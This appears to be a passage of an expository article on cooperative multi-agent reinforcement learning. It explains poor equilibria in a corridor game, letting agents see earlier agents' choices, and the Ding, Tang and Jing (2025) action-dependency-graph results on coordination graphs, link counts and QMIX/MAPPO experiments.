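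Under the theorem's conditions, which include 32 samples per update, a single agent reaches the goal during training with probability at most 0.45. For n agents the limit is 0.45ⁿ, or about 2% for five agents. In a run with two agents, learners with Gaussian policies stayed near zero return, while learners without this restriction came close to the best return. The proposed remedy is to represent each agent's policy with a diffusion model, a generative model that can represent several peaks. This improved results on benchmarks that included simulated robots and a version of StarCraft. It wouldn't help in the corridor game, where a single probability describes every possible policy.

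### Letting agents see earlier choices

The poor equilibrium depends on the robots choosing corridors without knowing each other's choice. Suppose robot 2 decides second and sees which corridor robot 1 has picked. Let q_a be the probability that it chooses a after robot 1 chose a, and q_b the probability that it chooses a after robot 1 chose b. The expected reward is

2p·q_a + (1 − p)(1 − q_b).

Robot 2 no longer has to balance the two cases. Its slope for q_a is 2p, which is positive whenever robot 1 sometimes tries a. Once q_a exceeds about 1/2, robot 1 does better in a. With a minimum probability of 0.01 for each action and a step size of 0.1, gradient learners that start in corridor b need about 250 updates to reach this point. Without such a minimum they can still get stuck, because if robot 1 never chooses a, the slope for q_a is zero and robot 2 never learns how to respond.

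Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much agents must see of each other's choices in larger teams. The agents decide in a fixed order. If each agent saw every earlier choice, the policy could represent any joint distribution, but a team of 100 would need 4,950 links between agents. The paper assumes that the joint Q-function is a sum of terms that each involve at most two agents. A *coordination graph* connects the agents that share a term. Agent i must then see the choice of every earlier agent that the graph connects to i or to any later agent.

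A joint policy is optimal if each agent's choice is the best one after every combination of choices it might see, including combinations that the policy never produces. The proof of this theorem works backwards from the last agent, which responds optimally to whatever it sees. Given this, the second-to-last agent's best choice makes the pair's choices jointly optimal, and the same argument extends back to the first agent.

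The number of links needed depends on the graph. In a line of 100 agents, each agent needs to see only the choice of the one before it, so 99 links are enough. In a star, every other agent sees the central agent's choice. In an 8 × 8 grid where agents decide row by row, an agent must see up to eight earlier choices, which have 390,625 possible combinations if each agent has five actions. Finding the order with the fewest links is NP-complete, so the paper uses a greedy rule.

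The direction of the links matters too. Suppose three agents in a line earn 2 if all choose action 0 and 1.2 if all choose action 1. If agent 2 sees agent 1 and agent 3 sees agent 2, agent 1 can switch to 0 and the others will follow. If agent 2 instead sees agents 1 and 3, who see nobody, the team can get stuck at 1.2, because agents 1 and 3 would have to switch at the same time.

In tests on stars, rings, trees and meshes with five actions per agent, policy iteration with the required links always reached the best joint action. Without links, agents often ended in poor equilibria. In the ring of five agents, for example, it is an equilibrium for every agent to choose action 0, which is worth 5, while the best joint action is worth 14.1.

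The gains were smaller with neural networks. Ding and colleagues added the links to QMIX and MAPPO, two methods that train separate policies with central information. In one test, the policies controlled the traffic lights at nine intersections, and each policy observed only the traffic at its own intersection. Over ten seeds, adding links made both methods learn faster but improved their final performance only marginally. In a very hard StarCraft battle, QMIX with a few links outperformed ordinary QMIX, but QMIX with all possible links did worse, perhaps because it needs more data. The researchers drew the coordination graph for StarCraft by hand, so the theorem doesn't apply to that test.

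Agents with these links must communicate at every step, even after training, and decide one after another, so in the line of 100 the last agent waits for 99 decisions. The assumption about pairs is also hard to satisfy in games with several states. It holds if both the rewards and the transition probabilities are sums of terms for linked pairs, but it fails if, for example, a parcel moves only when three robots lift it together.
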